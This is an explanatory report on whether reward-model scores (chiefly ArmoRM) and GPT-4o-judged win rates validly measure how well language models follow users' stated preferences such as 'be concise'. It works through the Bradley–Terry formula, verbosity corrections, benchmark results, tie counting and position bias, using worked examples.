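# Reward-model scores and GPT-4-judged win rates as measures of how well a language model follows stated preferences

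## What it means to follow a stated preference, and how it is scored

People who use language models often say how they want an answer written, such as briefly, formally or in a cheerful tone, as well as what they want to know. Researchers who try to make models better at following these preferences commonly use two automatic measures of success. One is a score from a reward model, a second model that rates responses with a number. The other is a win rate, the share of head-to-head comparisons in which a large general model such as GPT-4o picks one system's response over another's. Both are convenient, but it is less clear that either one measures how well a model follows a stated preference.

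Suppose a user asks "How do I look after a car battery?" and adds "be concise". One system answers, "Keep the terminals clean and tight, drive long enough to recharge it, and have it tested once a year." Another sends a 200-word numbered guide that covers scrubbing off corrosion with baking soda, checking the fluid level, what cold weather does to a battery and when to buy a new one. The short answer follows the user's preference better, and anyone can see that without an automated scorer.

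*Amulet* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way of steering a model toward stated preferences while it writes, and tests it on 6,440 questions. Comparing five methods across eight preferences and four main models requires about a million scores. A person who spent half a minute on each would need more than four years of full-time work. A program therefore does the scoring, and someone has to check whether its scores match a reader's judgment.

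### Following, quality and satisfaction

A stated preference is an explicit request, given with the question, about how to answer it. Preference-following is how well a response meets that request. In the Amulet experiments, the request is a sentence attached to the question, such as "Your answer should be concise as much as possible."

Much research on personalised assistants studies a harder task, in which the model has to find a preference in the user's history. Zhao, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Recognize Your Preferences?*, give the example of a user who says they don't like jazz and later asks for travel tips for New Orleans. In some of their test conversations, the user states the preference outright many turns earlier; in others, the user only reveals it by turning down suggestions. Guo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Natural Personalization*, grade preferences on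 four levels, from a direct statement to hints scattered over several conversations. Models did worse as the hints grew fainter. A model can fail these tests because it forgot the preference or never worked it out, but neither would explain a failure to follow "be concise" when it appears right next to the question.

(Economists use "stated preference" more broadly, for whatever people report about their own tastes, and contrast it with the "revealed preference" that shows in their choices. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) applies that pair of terms to language models themselves. Here the stated preference is always a user's instruction.)

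General quality, meaning how good a response is to a typical reader when nobody has stated a preference, is also a separate matter. The 200-word battery guide may well be the better piece of writing, but it still ignores the request. The reply "Look after it" is useless, even though it is about as concise as an answer can get.

Zhang and colleagues include among their examples the question "What happens if you give a man enough rope?", with a request for concision. Their method produced a 23-word answer that mentions hanging and then warns of a life-threatening situation, as though the question were literal. A competing method explained the idiom correctly in 40 words. The shorter answer is more concise but misses the meaning, so a single score for the pair depends on how much weight each quality gets.

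Existing benchmarks score preference-following in different ways. Zhao and colleagues use four yes-or-no checks for whether a response violates the preference, acknowledges it, invents a preference the user never had, and is helpful. A response that respects the preference but doesn't help counts as an error, so their accuracy figure combines compliance with usefulness. Guo and colleagues give one 1-to-5 rating for alignment with the preference and another for answer quality. Separate ratings are much more informative for testing whether a method improves preference-following, since a combined score can rise simply because the answers got better.

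Following a stated preference doesn't guarantee that the user will be satisfied, because people don't always ask for what they turn out to like. In *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026), 267 people chose between pairs of lotteries and then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would choose on their behalf. An agent that followed the written instructions matched 71% of the people's later choices, while an agent that saw only their earlier choices matched 74%. The gap closed when an AI wrote the instructions instead, which suggests that people had trouble putting their preferences into words. Choosing lotteries is very different from judging chat answers, and three points is a small gap, but the result indicates that an agent can follow instructions and still miss some of what the person wanted.

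*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) provides evidence closer to chat. It reanalyses 29,347 ratings that 1,396 people gave to responses from 21 models. Among responses to the same prompt, length was more strongly linked to ratings than any other feature measured, and a response one standard deviation longer scored about 5.6 points higher on a 100-point scale. People who had asked for shorter answers in feedback on other conversations gave length less weight, but a one-standard-deviation shift toward such requests reduced the 5.6-point difference by only about 0.8 points. Because these requests were feedback rather than instructions to the model, the result doesn't show that users who tell a model to be concise actually prefer long answers. It does show that satisfaction ratings are a poor substitute for a measure of compliance. If a user asks for a concise answer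 but would have enjoyed a longer one more, a measure of preference-following should still score the concise answer higher.

### The models involved, and the Bradley–Terry formula

In this report, the policy is the language model whose responses researchers want to score. The term comes from reinforcement learning, where a policy chooses the next action, which for a language model is the next piece of text. A reward model, such as the ArmoRM model that Zhang and colleagues used, is trained on preference or rating data to give a response a numerical score. A judge is a general language model that researchers prompt to rate responses or choose between them. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) describes the prompt as typically including a list of criteria, such as correctness and relevance. "Scorer" refers to both reward models and judges.

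Scores and comparisons are connected through a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, write it in a form that suits stated preferences well:

P(A preferred to B | i) = σ(u(i, A) − u(i, B)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here i is the user's intent, u(i, A) is how useful response A is to someone with that intent, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any difference into a probability between 0 and 1 and gives 0.5 when the scores are equal.

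The battery question can illustrate this with invented numbers. If the user wants a concise answer, the short reply might score 1.2 and the long guide 0.4. The difference is 0.8, and σ(0.8) is about 0.69, so the short reply should win roughly 69 comparisons in 100. If the user stated no preference, the same short reply might score 0.3 and the same guide 1.0. The difference is then −0.7, and the short reply should win about 33 times in 100. Under this model only differences between scores matter, so adding 10 to every score changes neither probability, and a score of 1.2 has no meaning by itself.

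A reward model is an estimate of u learned from labelled examples, so it depends heavily on what intent the annotators had in mind. A prompt never states the intent completely, and annotators fill in the rest differently. Pitis and colleagues cite agreement rates as low as about 65% when two people choose between two responses, where chance would give 50%. A reward model trained on such labels learns a blend of the annotators' unspoken assumptions. That blend may be a decent estimate of general quality, but it doesn't guarantee that the model's scores will change when a user types "be concise".

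### Why researchers automate the scoring

Cost is the plainest reason to use a language model as a judge. *STATe-of-Thoughts*, a 2026 paper on generating arguments with language models, describes such a judge as "cheap, fast, and reproducible".

In a check with 288 people, the judge's choice in *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) matched the human majority on 72.0% of argument pairs. Zhao and colleagues checked 200 of their own judge's verdicts by hand and found 5% of them wrong. The two figures aren't comparable, because whether a restaurant tip clashes with a stated dislike is close to a matter of fact, while which of two arguments is better depends more on opinion. Judging whether a response follows a preference like "be creative" seems closer to comparing arguments.

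The other reason is that open-ended answers have no answer key. Researchers can mark a multiple-choice test automatically, and some benchmarks offer four options of which only one fits the preference. But Guo and colleagues found scores so high on their multiple-choice questions that they suspect models spot the odd option out without knowing the preference. A word count can partly measure whether an open-ended answer is concise, but there is no such simple measure of whether it is "uplifting".

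There is also usually no scorer built to measure how well a model follows stated preferences. Zhang and colleagues say they had difficulty finding data to train a reward model for their preferences, so they used the instruction-following score of an existing one. This is reasonable, but it uses the existing model outside the setting it was built for. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), who apply measurement theory from the social sciences to AI evaluation, argue in *Position* that researchers must re-examine a measure's validity each time they use it in a new setting.

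### What a valid score has to do

Wallach and colleagues separate the definition of a concept from the instrument that measures it, and the instruction "be concise" shows why that helps. "Look after it." is nearly perfect if concise means "as few words as possible", but the 19-word answer is better if it means "no words the question doesn't need". A scorer given only the phrase "be concise" will apply some mixture of these definitions, and its users won't know what the mixture is.

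Once preference-following is defined, a score is valid to the extent that it varies with preference-following and with nothing else. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested seven judges on whether scientific claims went beyond their evidence. The study made small edits to the claims, only some of which changed the correct verdict. The judges kept their verdict 94.5% of the time when they should have kept it, but changed it only 31.9% of the time when they should have changed it. A judge that always returned the same verdict would score 100% on the first measure and zero on the second, so stability alone is no evidence of validity. Overclaiming is not preference-following, and a judge might do better with a preference such as "be concise", but these results are a good reason to test whether a judge's verdict changes when preference-following does.

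For stated preferences, validity comes down to three demands.

The scorer must take the stated preference into account. If the preference changes from "be concise" to "be thorough" while the two battery answers stay the same, the verdict should flip. If it doesn't, the scorer is measuring general quality or something else unrelated to the request.

The score must also ignore features that the preference doesn't concern. These vary by request, so no fixed list works for every preference. For example, length should affect the score when the user asks for a concise answer, but not when they ask for a formal one.

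Finally, the scorer's errors must be independent of the system it scores. Mistakes that fall at random on all systems are tolerable because they average out. Suppose the error on a single response has a standard deviation of 0.2, on a scale from 0 to 1, and researchers compare two systems on 500 questions. With independent errors, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of 0.2 × √(2/500), or about 0.013. But if the scorer overrates one system's habitual phrasing by 0.05, perhaps because the same data shaped the scorer and that system, two equally compliant systems will appear to differ by about four standard errors, which most readers would take for a solid result.

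Comparing the scorer with human labels doesn't necessarily expose such an error. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) points out that if the human judgments are unsound, a judge can agree with them closely by reproducing their faults. More data doesn't remove the error either. With 50,000 questions, the random error shrinks to about 0.001, but the false gap of 0.05 remains.

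## How ArmoRM turns a response into a number

A reward model's ability to meet those demands depends on its training data and how it combines its predictions into one score. ArmoRM, short for Absolute-Rating Multi-Objective Reward Model, is a good one to examine because its developers published the model, the training recipe and the list of datasets. It predicts 19 ratings for a response, subtracts a verbosity penalty from each, and adds them up using weights that depend on the prompt.

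Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, built ArmoRM this way because most reward models give a number without explanation. If a developer could see that a score came 40% from helpfulness and 60% from length, they would know that the reward model had a length bias and could remove the length part.

### From text to 19 ratings

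ArmoRM starts from Llama-3 8B, an eight-billion-parameter language model that Meta released in 2024. Wang and colleagues removed the model's final layer, which predicts the next token (piece of text), and kept the rest, which they call the backbone. Given a prompt followed by a response, the backbone produces a list of 4,096 numbers at the final token, and this list acts as a summary of the whole text.

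ArmoRM's backbone takes its parameters from FsfairX, an earlier reward model trained with the Bradley–Terry formula to pick the preferred response in a pair. Pairwise labels don't record how far apart the ratings were, so a pair rated 1 and 5 gets the same label as a pair rated 2 and 3. ArmoRM's first training stage therefore uses the original ratings.

In that stage, a linear layer learns to predict the ratings from the backbone's summary. If x is the prompt, y the response, f(x, y) the summary and r the list of ratings that the response received, training looks for the weights w that minimise the average of

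‖wᵀ f(x, y) − r‖²

This is the squared gap between predicted and actual ratings, summed over the objectives. The paper's version also lets training adjust the backbone, but Wang and colleagues kept the backbone fixed and fitted only w. That left 19 × 4,096 weights to learn, or about 78,000, which is few enough for ordinary linear regression on a CPU. Each predicted rating is therefore a weighted sum of features the backbone already had. If those features don't encode whether an answer is uplifting, for example, no choice of w will recover that information.

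Wang and colleagues give an example in ArmoRM's model card. The prompt asks for synonyms of "beautiful", and the response is a bare list of nine words. Human annotators had rated the response 3 for helpfulness, 3 for correctness, 4 for coherence, 2 for complexity and 2 for verbosity, on a scale from 0 to 4. ArmoRM predicted 2.78, 2.86, 3.48, 1.38 and 1.30. All five predictions are below the human ratings, by between 0.14 and 0.70 points. One example can't establish how accurate the model is, but it does show that each of the 19 numbers is an estimate of the rating that a particular group of raters would have given.

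### Who rated the training data

The ratings come from eight datasets.

| Dataset | Examples | What the ratings cover | Who gave them |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 35,000 | Helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity, verbosity | About 200 people in the United States |
| UltraFeedback | 240,000 | Overall score, instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness | GPT-4 |
| BeaverTails-30k | 30,000 | Whether the response is safe | People, judging by the title of the dataset's paper |
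| CodeUltraFeedback | 50,000 | Complexity, style, explanation, instruction-following and readability of code | A language model, judging by the title of the dataset's paper |
| Prometheus | 200,000 | A single score | Not named in the ArmoRM paper |
| Argilla-Capybara | 15,000 | Overall quality | Not named in the ArmoRM paper |
| Argilla-OpenOrca | 13,000 | A score labelled "judge-lm" | Not named, though the label suggests a language model |
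| Argilla-Math-Preferences | 2,400 | Instruction-following, pooled with UltraFeedback's | Not named in the ArmoRM paper |

Wang and colleagues identify the raters for only two datasets, HelpSteer and UltraFeedback. The BeaverTails paper's title describes its data as a "human-preference dataset", and the CodeUltraFeedback paper's title describes its data as an "LLM-as-a-judge dataset". Going by these descriptions, people rated about 65,000 of the roughly 585,000 examples (11%), and language models rated at least 290,000 (about half). The rest have no named rater.

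The datasets also used different scales. HelpSteer's ran from 0 to 4 and UltraFeedback's from 1 to 10, while BeaverTails used only true and false. Wang and colleagues converted all the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1. They kept similar objectives separate where the raters and instructions differed, so helpfulness in HelpSteer and in UltraFeedback counts as two of the 19 objectives. No example has all 19 ratings, and training skips the missing ones.

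The objective most relevant to stated preferences is UltraFeedback's instruction-following. HelpSteer has no equivalent, so almost all the training data for this objective came from GPT-4. ArmoRM's instruction-following score therefore estimates GPT-4's rating rather than a person's, and it may share errors with win rates from a GPT-4-family judge. Zhang and colleagues used the two measures together for Amulet.

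### The gate and the verbosity correction

To compare two responses, ArmoRM combines the 19 scores it gives each one into a single number. It weights the scores differently depending on the prompt, because safety should count heavily when a prompt could lead to a dangerous answer and hardly at all for an algebra question. The weights come from a gate, a small neural network that takes only the backbone's summary of the prompt and produces 19 weights, none of them negative, that add up to 1. Machine-learning researchers call this kind of arrangement a mixture of experts.

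The gate doesn't take the response as input, so two answers to the same prompt always get the same weights. A stated preference such as "be concise" is part of the prompt, so it can change the weights. It can also change the predicted ratings, because the backbone processes the prompt and the response together. The design doesn't guarantee either effect.

There was a complication. Wang and colleagues found that most of the objectives were "highly correlated with verbosity", so any set of non-negative weights would produce a score that favoured verbose answers. They dealt with this by adjusting each objective before applying the weights:

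r'_i = r_i − λ_i · r_verbose

Here r_i is the predicted rating on objective i, and r_verbose is the predicted rating on HelpSteer's verbosity objective. It is an estimate of how verbose HelpSteer's annotators would have found the response, not a word count. Each λ_i is a constant, set so that the adjusted rating has no rank correlation with predicted verbosity across the UltraFeedback data. The overall score is then the weighted sum

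R = g_1 r'_1 + g_2 r'_2 + … + g_19 r'_19

where g_1 to g_19 are the gate's weights for that prompt.

The second training stage teaches the gate which weights to give. It uses about a million pairs of responses from ten datasets, each with one response marked as chosen and the other as rejected, and minimises the average of

−log σ(β(R_chosen − R_rejected))

This is the Bradley–Terry formula again, with a scaling factor β. The loss is small when the chosen response scores well above the rejected one. Training adjusts β and the gate but leaves the backbone and the 19-rating layer fixed.

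A person can inspect the resulting weights, although they don't always make sense. For the question about synonyms of "beautiful", Wang and colleagues list the three largest coefficients after the correction as 0.199 for code complexity, −0.109 for verbosity and 0.079 for UltraFeedback's instruction-following. The negative coefficient is the verbosity penalty, combined over all the objectives. But it's hard to see why code complexity should matter most for this question. The loss depends only on whether the gate ranks pairs correctly, so training doesn't favor weights that match the names of the objectives.

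### A worked comparison

An invented example with two objectives shows how much the correction can matter. The gate weights helpfulness at 0.6 and instruction-following at 0.4 for the prompt, and λ is 0.3 for helpfulness and 0.2 for instruction-following. Response A is long and response B is short.

| | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| Instruction-following | 0.60 | 0.64 |
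| Verbosity | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| **Score without the correction** | **0.660** | **0.652** |
| Helpfulness, corrected | 0.46 | 0.54 |
| Instruction-following, corrected | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| **Score with the correction** | **0.452** | **0.548** |

Without the correction, A scores 0.6 × 0.70 + 0.4 × 0.60 = 0.660 and beats B by 0.008. The correction subtracts 0.3 × 0.80 = 0.24 from A's helpfulness score and 0.12 from B's. It also subtracts 0.16 from A's instruction-following score and 0.08 from B's. B then beats A by 0.096, twelve times A's earlier lead.

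If the user asked for a concise answer, B probably should win. But the correction would have helped B just as much if the user had stated no preference, so B's win is weak evidence that the score depends on the request.

The correction works against a user who asked for a long, detailed answer, because the values of λ are constants and the penalty on A is the same whatever the user wants. The request can still affect the scores, since the backbone might rate A higher on instruction-following and B lower. With these weights, though, A has to beat B by more than 0.20 on instruction-following to win overall. Without the correction, A would win even if it trailed B by up to 0.06. The gate could help by moving weight toward instruction-following, where λ is smaller, but even with all the weight there, A would need a lead of more than 0.08.

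The gate can't cancel the penalty by putting weight on the verbosity objective either. If the zero-correlation rule applies to that objective too, its λ must be 1, which subtracts verbosity from itself and leaves zero. As long as the other values of λ are positive, no set of gate weights can reward verbosity directly.

This design is reasonable for scoring general quality, where researchers mostly want to stop a policy from padding its answers. It suits preferences about length less well. The correction removes the link with verbosity only on average over UltraFeedback, so the scores could still favor long answers on prompts that ask for short ones, offset by a bias toward short answers on prompts that ask for long ones.

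### The overall score and the raw objectives

ArmoRM returns the 19 predicted ratings and the overall score as separate outputs, and a researcher can report either. Each rating, such as the one for instruction-following, is a raw prediction from the linear layer. Only the overall score includes the verbosity correction and the gate's weighting.

In the worked example, the raw helpfulness score is higher for A (0.70 to 0.66), while the raw instruction-following score is higher for B (0.64 to 0.60). The overall score is higher for B by a much wider margin than either. A report that "ArmoRM preferred B" is therefore incomplete unless it identifies which score was compared.

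There is good reason to measure preference-following with the instruction-following objective, because the overall score also covers honesty, safety, code style and much else. Using the raw objective also avoids the fixed penalty on long answers. But it keeps any correlation the objective had with verbosity, and Wang and colleagues introduced the correction because most objectives correlated strongly with verbosity. A raw score could therefore favour the longer of two answers even when the user asked for a short one.

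The raw objective scores also don't reflect the second stage of training, the only stage in which ArmoRM learned from comparisons between whole responses. Wang and colleagues' published benchmark results are for the complete system with its gate, so they don't measure how well the instruction-following objective works by itself.

### What a score of 0.40 means

In the model card, Wang and colleagues convert raw scores on the HelpSteer objectives back to the original rating scale by multiplying by 5 and subtracting 0.5. A helpfulness score of 0.40 predicts a rating of 1.5 out of 4, and A's 0.04 lead on helpfulness in the worked example equals 0.2 rating points. They give this conversion only for HelpSteer, so a score of 0.40 on instruction-following doesn't convert in the same way.

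An overall score of 0.40 can't be translated this way because it is a weighted mix of ratings from different raters using different scales, minus a penalty. It isn't a probability either. The model card's sample code describes the score as between 0 and 1, but the formula doesn't enforce those limits.

Percentage changes in the score are misleading too, because its zero point is arbitrary. A rise in raw helpfulness from 0.40 to 0.44 is a 10% increase, but on HelpSteer's own scale the same change is from 1.5 to 1.7, a 13% increase. Neither percentage measures how much happier users would be.

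A researcher would need β to turn a difference in overall scores into the chance that someone would prefer one response. In the worked example, B leads by 0.096, so the Bradley–Terry formula gives B a 72% chance of winning if β is 10 and a chance above 99.9% if β is 100. Wang and colleagues report that β started at 100 before training but don't give its final value. Even with the right value, the result would estimate how often B wins, not how much better it is, since nearly everyone might choose B for being slightly tidier.

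In the paper on *reward-lens*, a software library for studying the internals of reward models, Nadaf (2026) shows how much the scale of scores varies between reward models. Nadaf ran ArmoRM and Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 on the same pairs of preferred and rejected responses and recorded the average size of the gap between their scores within each pair.

| Type of pair | Number of pairs | ArmoRM | Skywork |
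|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 200 | 0.08 | 6.4 |
| Safety | 200 | 0.10 | 9.4 |
| Correctness | 200 | 0.02 | 4.5 |
| Verbosity | 95 | 0.05 | 5.2 |

Skywork's score gaps are 80 to 225 times larger than ArmoRM's. The two models were right almost equally often on a separate set of diagnostic pairs (93.5% for Skywork and 94.2% for ArmoRM), so the larger gaps don't make Skywork a better judge. Nadaf's figures for ArmoRM use a plain average of the 19 objectives, without the gate or the verbosity correction, so gaps in the actual overall score may be larger or smaller. The figures are still a reason not to dismiss an ArmoRM difference of 0.05 as tiny or treat a Skywork difference of 5 as huge.

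Scores from different prompts are also hard to compare, even within ArmoRM. The gate changes the weights from prompt to prompt, so a lead of 0.05 may reflect helpfulness on one question and mostly safety on the next. The second training stage compares only responses to the same prompt, so it doesn't require a 0.40 on one prompt to equal a 0.40 on another. An average difference over hundreds of questions therefore combines leads that may not be comparable. One way around this is to use only the order of the scores. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) compared the preferences of many reward models by ranking the responses to each prompt and averaging the ranks.

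### ArmoRM on RewardBench, then and now

ArmoRM became popular largely because of *RewardBench* (2024), a benchmark of chat, reasoning and safety prompts, each with a chosen and a rejected response. A reward model gets an item right if it scores the chosen response higher, so random guessing gets about 50% right.

In mid-2024, Wang and colleagues reported an overall score of 89.0 for ArmoRM, against 84.2 for GPT-4 Turbo as a judge and 83.3 for GPT-4o. A reward model from Nvidia with 340 billion parameters, more than forty times ArmoRM's size, scored only 0.3 points higher than ArmoRM. The Bradley–Terry model that supplied ArmoRM's backbone scored 83.6. ArmoRM's improvement over that model came mainly from reasoning and from Chat Hard, the more difficult of the two chat categories, where it scored 76.8 against 65.1. It scored 2.5 points lower on ordinary chat. In a blog post, Wang, Xiong and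 colleagues (2024) suggested that ArmoRM could replace GPT-4 in many annotation jobs and even judge public benchmarks.

Doubts about RewardBench soon followed. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among the top reward models, those with higher RewardBench scores tended to produce worse language models when used for training. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested 31 open reward models and found that those scoring over 90 on RewardBench didn't reliably do better on other tests than those scoring about 80.

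They also tested ArmoRM on seven benchmarks or collected existing results for it. The table compares it with GPT-4o and with the smallest of their new models, which has 0.6 billion parameters.

| Benchmark | What it emphasises | ArmoRM | GPT-4o | Skywork-Reward-V2, 0.6B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | Chat, reasoning and safety pairs | 90.4 | 86.7 | 85.2 |
| RewardBench 2 | Picking the best of four responses | 66.5 | 64.9 | 61.3 |
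| PPE Preference | Choices made by real users | 60.6 | 67.7 | 65.3 |
| PPE Correctness | Questions with checkable answers | 60.6 | 67.1 | 68.3 |
| RMB | Picking the best of several responses | 64.6 | 73.8 | 74.5 |
| RM-Bench | Small changes in content, and style bias | 69.2 | 73.1 | 74.4 |
| JudgeBench | Difficult pairs | 59.7 | 59.8 | 67.6 |
| Average | | 67.4 | 70.4 | 70.9 |

ArmoRM beats GPT-4o on the two RewardBench tests and loses on the other five, though by only 0.1 on JudgeBench. The result on real users' choices is probably the most worrying for anyone who wants to use ArmoRM in place of human readers, because 60.6% isn't far above the 50% that guessing would give. Liu and colleagues chose the benchmarks and have an interest in making older models look weak. But a model less than a tenth of ArmoRM's size has a higher average, and I expect that would still be true with a somewhat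 different choice of tests.

RewardBench 2 better shows how far the field has moved. Malik and colleagues built it from 1,865 prompts, most of them real user requests that hadn't appeared in earlier tests. On most items, a reward model has to pick the one correct response out of four, so guessing would score 25%. Models score about 20 points lower on average than on the original RewardBench. ArmoRM scores 66.5, while the leader in their 2025 results, a Skywork-Reward-V2 model that also has eight billion parameters, scores 84.1. The benchmark is still in use. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) tests judges on it, and Stanford AIMS Lab, whose *RewardBench 2* page lists results for 188 systems, doesn't consider the test saturated.

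A high score on RewardBench 2 predicts some practical usefulness. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models each pick the best of 16 responses on seven other tests, and the models' RewardBench 2 scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of their picks. The correlation was lower for IFEval, which tests whether responses obey explicit instructions, the ability that matters most for stated preferences.

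The Precise Instruction Following section of RewardBench 2 comes close to measuring that ability directly. It has 160 prompts with an added constraint, such as "Answer without the letter u". Each prompt has four responses, and a program checks that one meets the constraint and three don't. All four come from the same language model, which keeps their general quality roughly equal, so a scorer can't do well just by choosing the better-written answer. The benchmark's overall leader got 66.3% of these right. Claude Opus 4, acting as a judge, got 41.9%, and the first-generation Skywork model based on Llama-3.1 8B got 42.5%.

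These constraints are stricter than "be concise" or "be creative", and a reward model might handle loose preferences better than exact ones. But several models with overall scores above 75 got fewer than 42% of these items right, so ArmoRM's overall score of 66.5 is weak evidence of how well it recognises a response that does what the user asked.

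## How a judged win rate is produced

A judge usually gets two responses together and picks one, whereas ArmoRM scores one response at a time and researchers compare the scores afterwards.

In the earlier battery example, where the preference is for a concise answer, a program pastes the question, the preference and both answers into a template, labels the short answer A and the long guide B, and sends the text to GPT-4o, which returns the letter of the winning answer. The program repeats this for every question in the test set and counts each system's wins. If the system with the short answers won 340 of 548 comparisons, its win rate would be 62%.

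A judged win rate depends on how the judge's prompt words the task, which answer comes first, how ties are counted and which system supplies the competing answer. Researchers make these choices before the judge sees anything, and each one can change the win rate by many points.

### The wording of the judge's instructions

Two projects from 2023 made this kind of test common. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) introduced MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions in eight categories such as writing, maths and coding, and used GPT-4 to judge the answers. The other project, AlpacaEval, is an automatic evaluator for models that follow instructions, and a later version corrects its win rates for answer length. Arena-Hard v2, a more recent test, uses GPT-4.1 as its default judge. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM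 Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports results on Arena-Hard v2's creative-writing questions, with Gemini-2.0-flash as the opponent for every system.

These benchmarks measure general quality. The default MT-Bench prompt tells the judge to choose the assistant that follows the user's instructions and answers the question better, and to consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail. A request to be concise would count as an instruction, but the judge would have to weigh it against depth and detail. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that their study combines these qualities into one measure.

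Researchers who study stated preferences therefore rewrite the prompt. Zhang and colleagues adapted AlpacaEval's prompt for Amulet. Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also adapted it in *T-POP*, which presents a steering method that learns what a user likes from their choices between pairs of responses. Both teams used GPT-4o as the judge and some of the same preferences, but they asked the judge different questions.

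| | MT-Bench | Amulet | T-POP |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the judge should pick | The assistant that follows instructions and answers the question better | The response that answers the question while better matching the preference, without unnecessary details | The response that better embodies the preference, "not general quality" |
| Can it declare a tie? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Does it explain its choice first? | Yes | No | No |

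The difference matters most when a response follows the preference but answers the question poorly. Suppose one system replies "Look after it" to the battery question and another gives the 19-word answer about terminals, driving and an annual test. "Look after it" should probably win under the T-POP prompt, because the stated preference is for an answer that is as concise as possible, but it should lose under the Amulet prompt, because it doesn't answer the question.

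Over a whole test set, this can change the win rate a lot. Suppose a method gives the shorter answer on 90 of 100 questions, but cuts 25 of those answers so far that they no longer help. A judge that followed the T-POP prompt exactly would give the method a win rate of 90%, and one that followed the Amulet prompt would give it about 65%. Each figure would be correct for its prompt. The 90% is closer to a pure measure of preference-following, but reporting it alone would not show that 25 of the answers were useless.

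The Amulet prompt also makes the win rate for "verbose" hard to interpret, because its instruction to favour responses "without including unnecessary or irrelevant details" applies whatever the preference is. A user who asks for the most verbose answer possible has more or less asked for unnecessary details, so a judge that took the instruction literally would mark a response down for complying. GPT-4o may not take it so literally.

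The same prompt ends by asking for the ranking that most people would give, so GPT-4o has to predict other people's opinions, which isn't quite the same as applying the criterion itself. The prediction may be more useful for a preference such as "be uplifting", where people differ, but for "be concise" it could bring back the general liking for longer answers that the preference was supposed to override.

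### From verdicts to a percentage

If a judge can declare ties, the usual win rate counts each one as half a win:

W = (wins + ½ × ties) / n

where n is the number of comparisons. Under this rule two identical systems get 50% whether the judge calls every comparison a tie or splits its choices evenly.

Not every paper uses this definition. Zhang and colleagues report wins, ties and losses separately, and count a tie as half only when they convert the verdicts into Bradley–Terry scores. In Amulet's weakest result on the Personal dataset, a set of 548 questions, it won 47% of comparisons and tied 21%, which leaves 32% lost. Those verdicts could appear in a paper as any of three win rates:

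- 47%, if only outright wins count
- 57.5%, if ties count as half
- 59.5%, if the researchers drop the ties and divide wins by wins plus losses

Someone who saw only the 47% might think Amulet had lost. T-POP's judge has no option for a tie, so when two responses are equally good, its choice must depend on something else, such as their order.

A win rate also carries sampling error, because a different set of questions would have given a somewhat different result. Without ties, an approximate 95% confidence interval is

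W ± 1.96 × √(W(1 − W) / n)

For 340 wins in 548 comparisons, W is 0.620 and the standard error is 0.021, so the interval runs from about 58% to 66%. Ties narrow the interval slightly. If w is the share of wins and t the share of ties, the standard error is √((w + t/4 − W²) / n). Amulet's 47% wins and 21% ties give a W of 57.5% plus or minus 3.7 points, which is clearly above 50%.

Confidence intervals also narrow as the win rate approaches 100%. At 97% on 548 questions, the margin is about 1.4 points either way, and a 0.4-point gap between two systems is a difference of two questions.

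These intervals reflect only the uncertainty from the choice of questions, not any consistent bias in the judge. Asking the judge about each pair twice doesn't double n, because both verdicts concern the same question and the same two answers.

### Which response comes first

Judges often favour a response because of where it appears in the prompt, a tendency called position bias. Zheng and colleagues tested for it by having GPT-3.5 answer each question twice and asking a judge to compare the two answers in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict both times in 65.0% of cases, favoured whichever answer came first in 30.0%, and favoured whichever came second in 5.0%. Claude-v1 was consistent in only 23.8% of cases and favoured the first answer in the rest, apart from a few replies in the wrong format. The two answers were often nearly the same, which made the test hard, but the results show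 how much order can matter in such cases.

The standard remedy is to judge every pair in both orders. In the invented results below, a judge compares systems X and Y on 100 questions.

| Verdict with X first | Verdict with Y first | Questions | Counted as |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | X | 45 | Win for X |
| Y | Y | 25 | Win for Y |
| X | Y | 24 | Tie (the judge chose the first response both times) |
| Y | X | 6 | Tie (the judge chose the second response both times) |

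X would have won 45 + 24 = 69% of comparisons if the researchers had always put it first, and 45 + 6 = 51% if they had always put it second. Judging each pair in both orders and counting the 30 inconsistent pairs as ties gives 45 + 15 = 60%. Zheng and colleagues use this rule, but they also suggest choosing the order at random for each question, which requires only one judgment per pair instead of two. Random ordering also gives 60% on average, but the result is noisier and doesn't show how many verdicts depended on the order.

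Position bias persists in newer judges, although some have much less of it. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) measured it in 21 judges by showing them every pair in both orders and taking the distance between 50% and the share of verdicts for the first response. The invented judge above would score 0.09, because it picked the first response in 118 of 200 verdicts. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.002 and Qwen 3 8B scored 0.192. Small and cheap models generally did worst.

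A judge can score low on that measure and still be inconsistent. If it favoured whichever response came first on some pairs and whichever came second on an equal number, it would score zero, even though swapping the order changed its verdict on all of them. Studies that count changed verdicts report larger order effects. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) gave three models 1,120 pairs of answers in both orders, and the verdicts were inconsistent for 25.3% of pairs with Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, 44.4% with Qwen-3-4B and 76.2% with Llama3-8B. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), which compares responses that contain advertising, eight judges failed the swap test 31.4% of the time on average, and the best failed 24.4% of the time.

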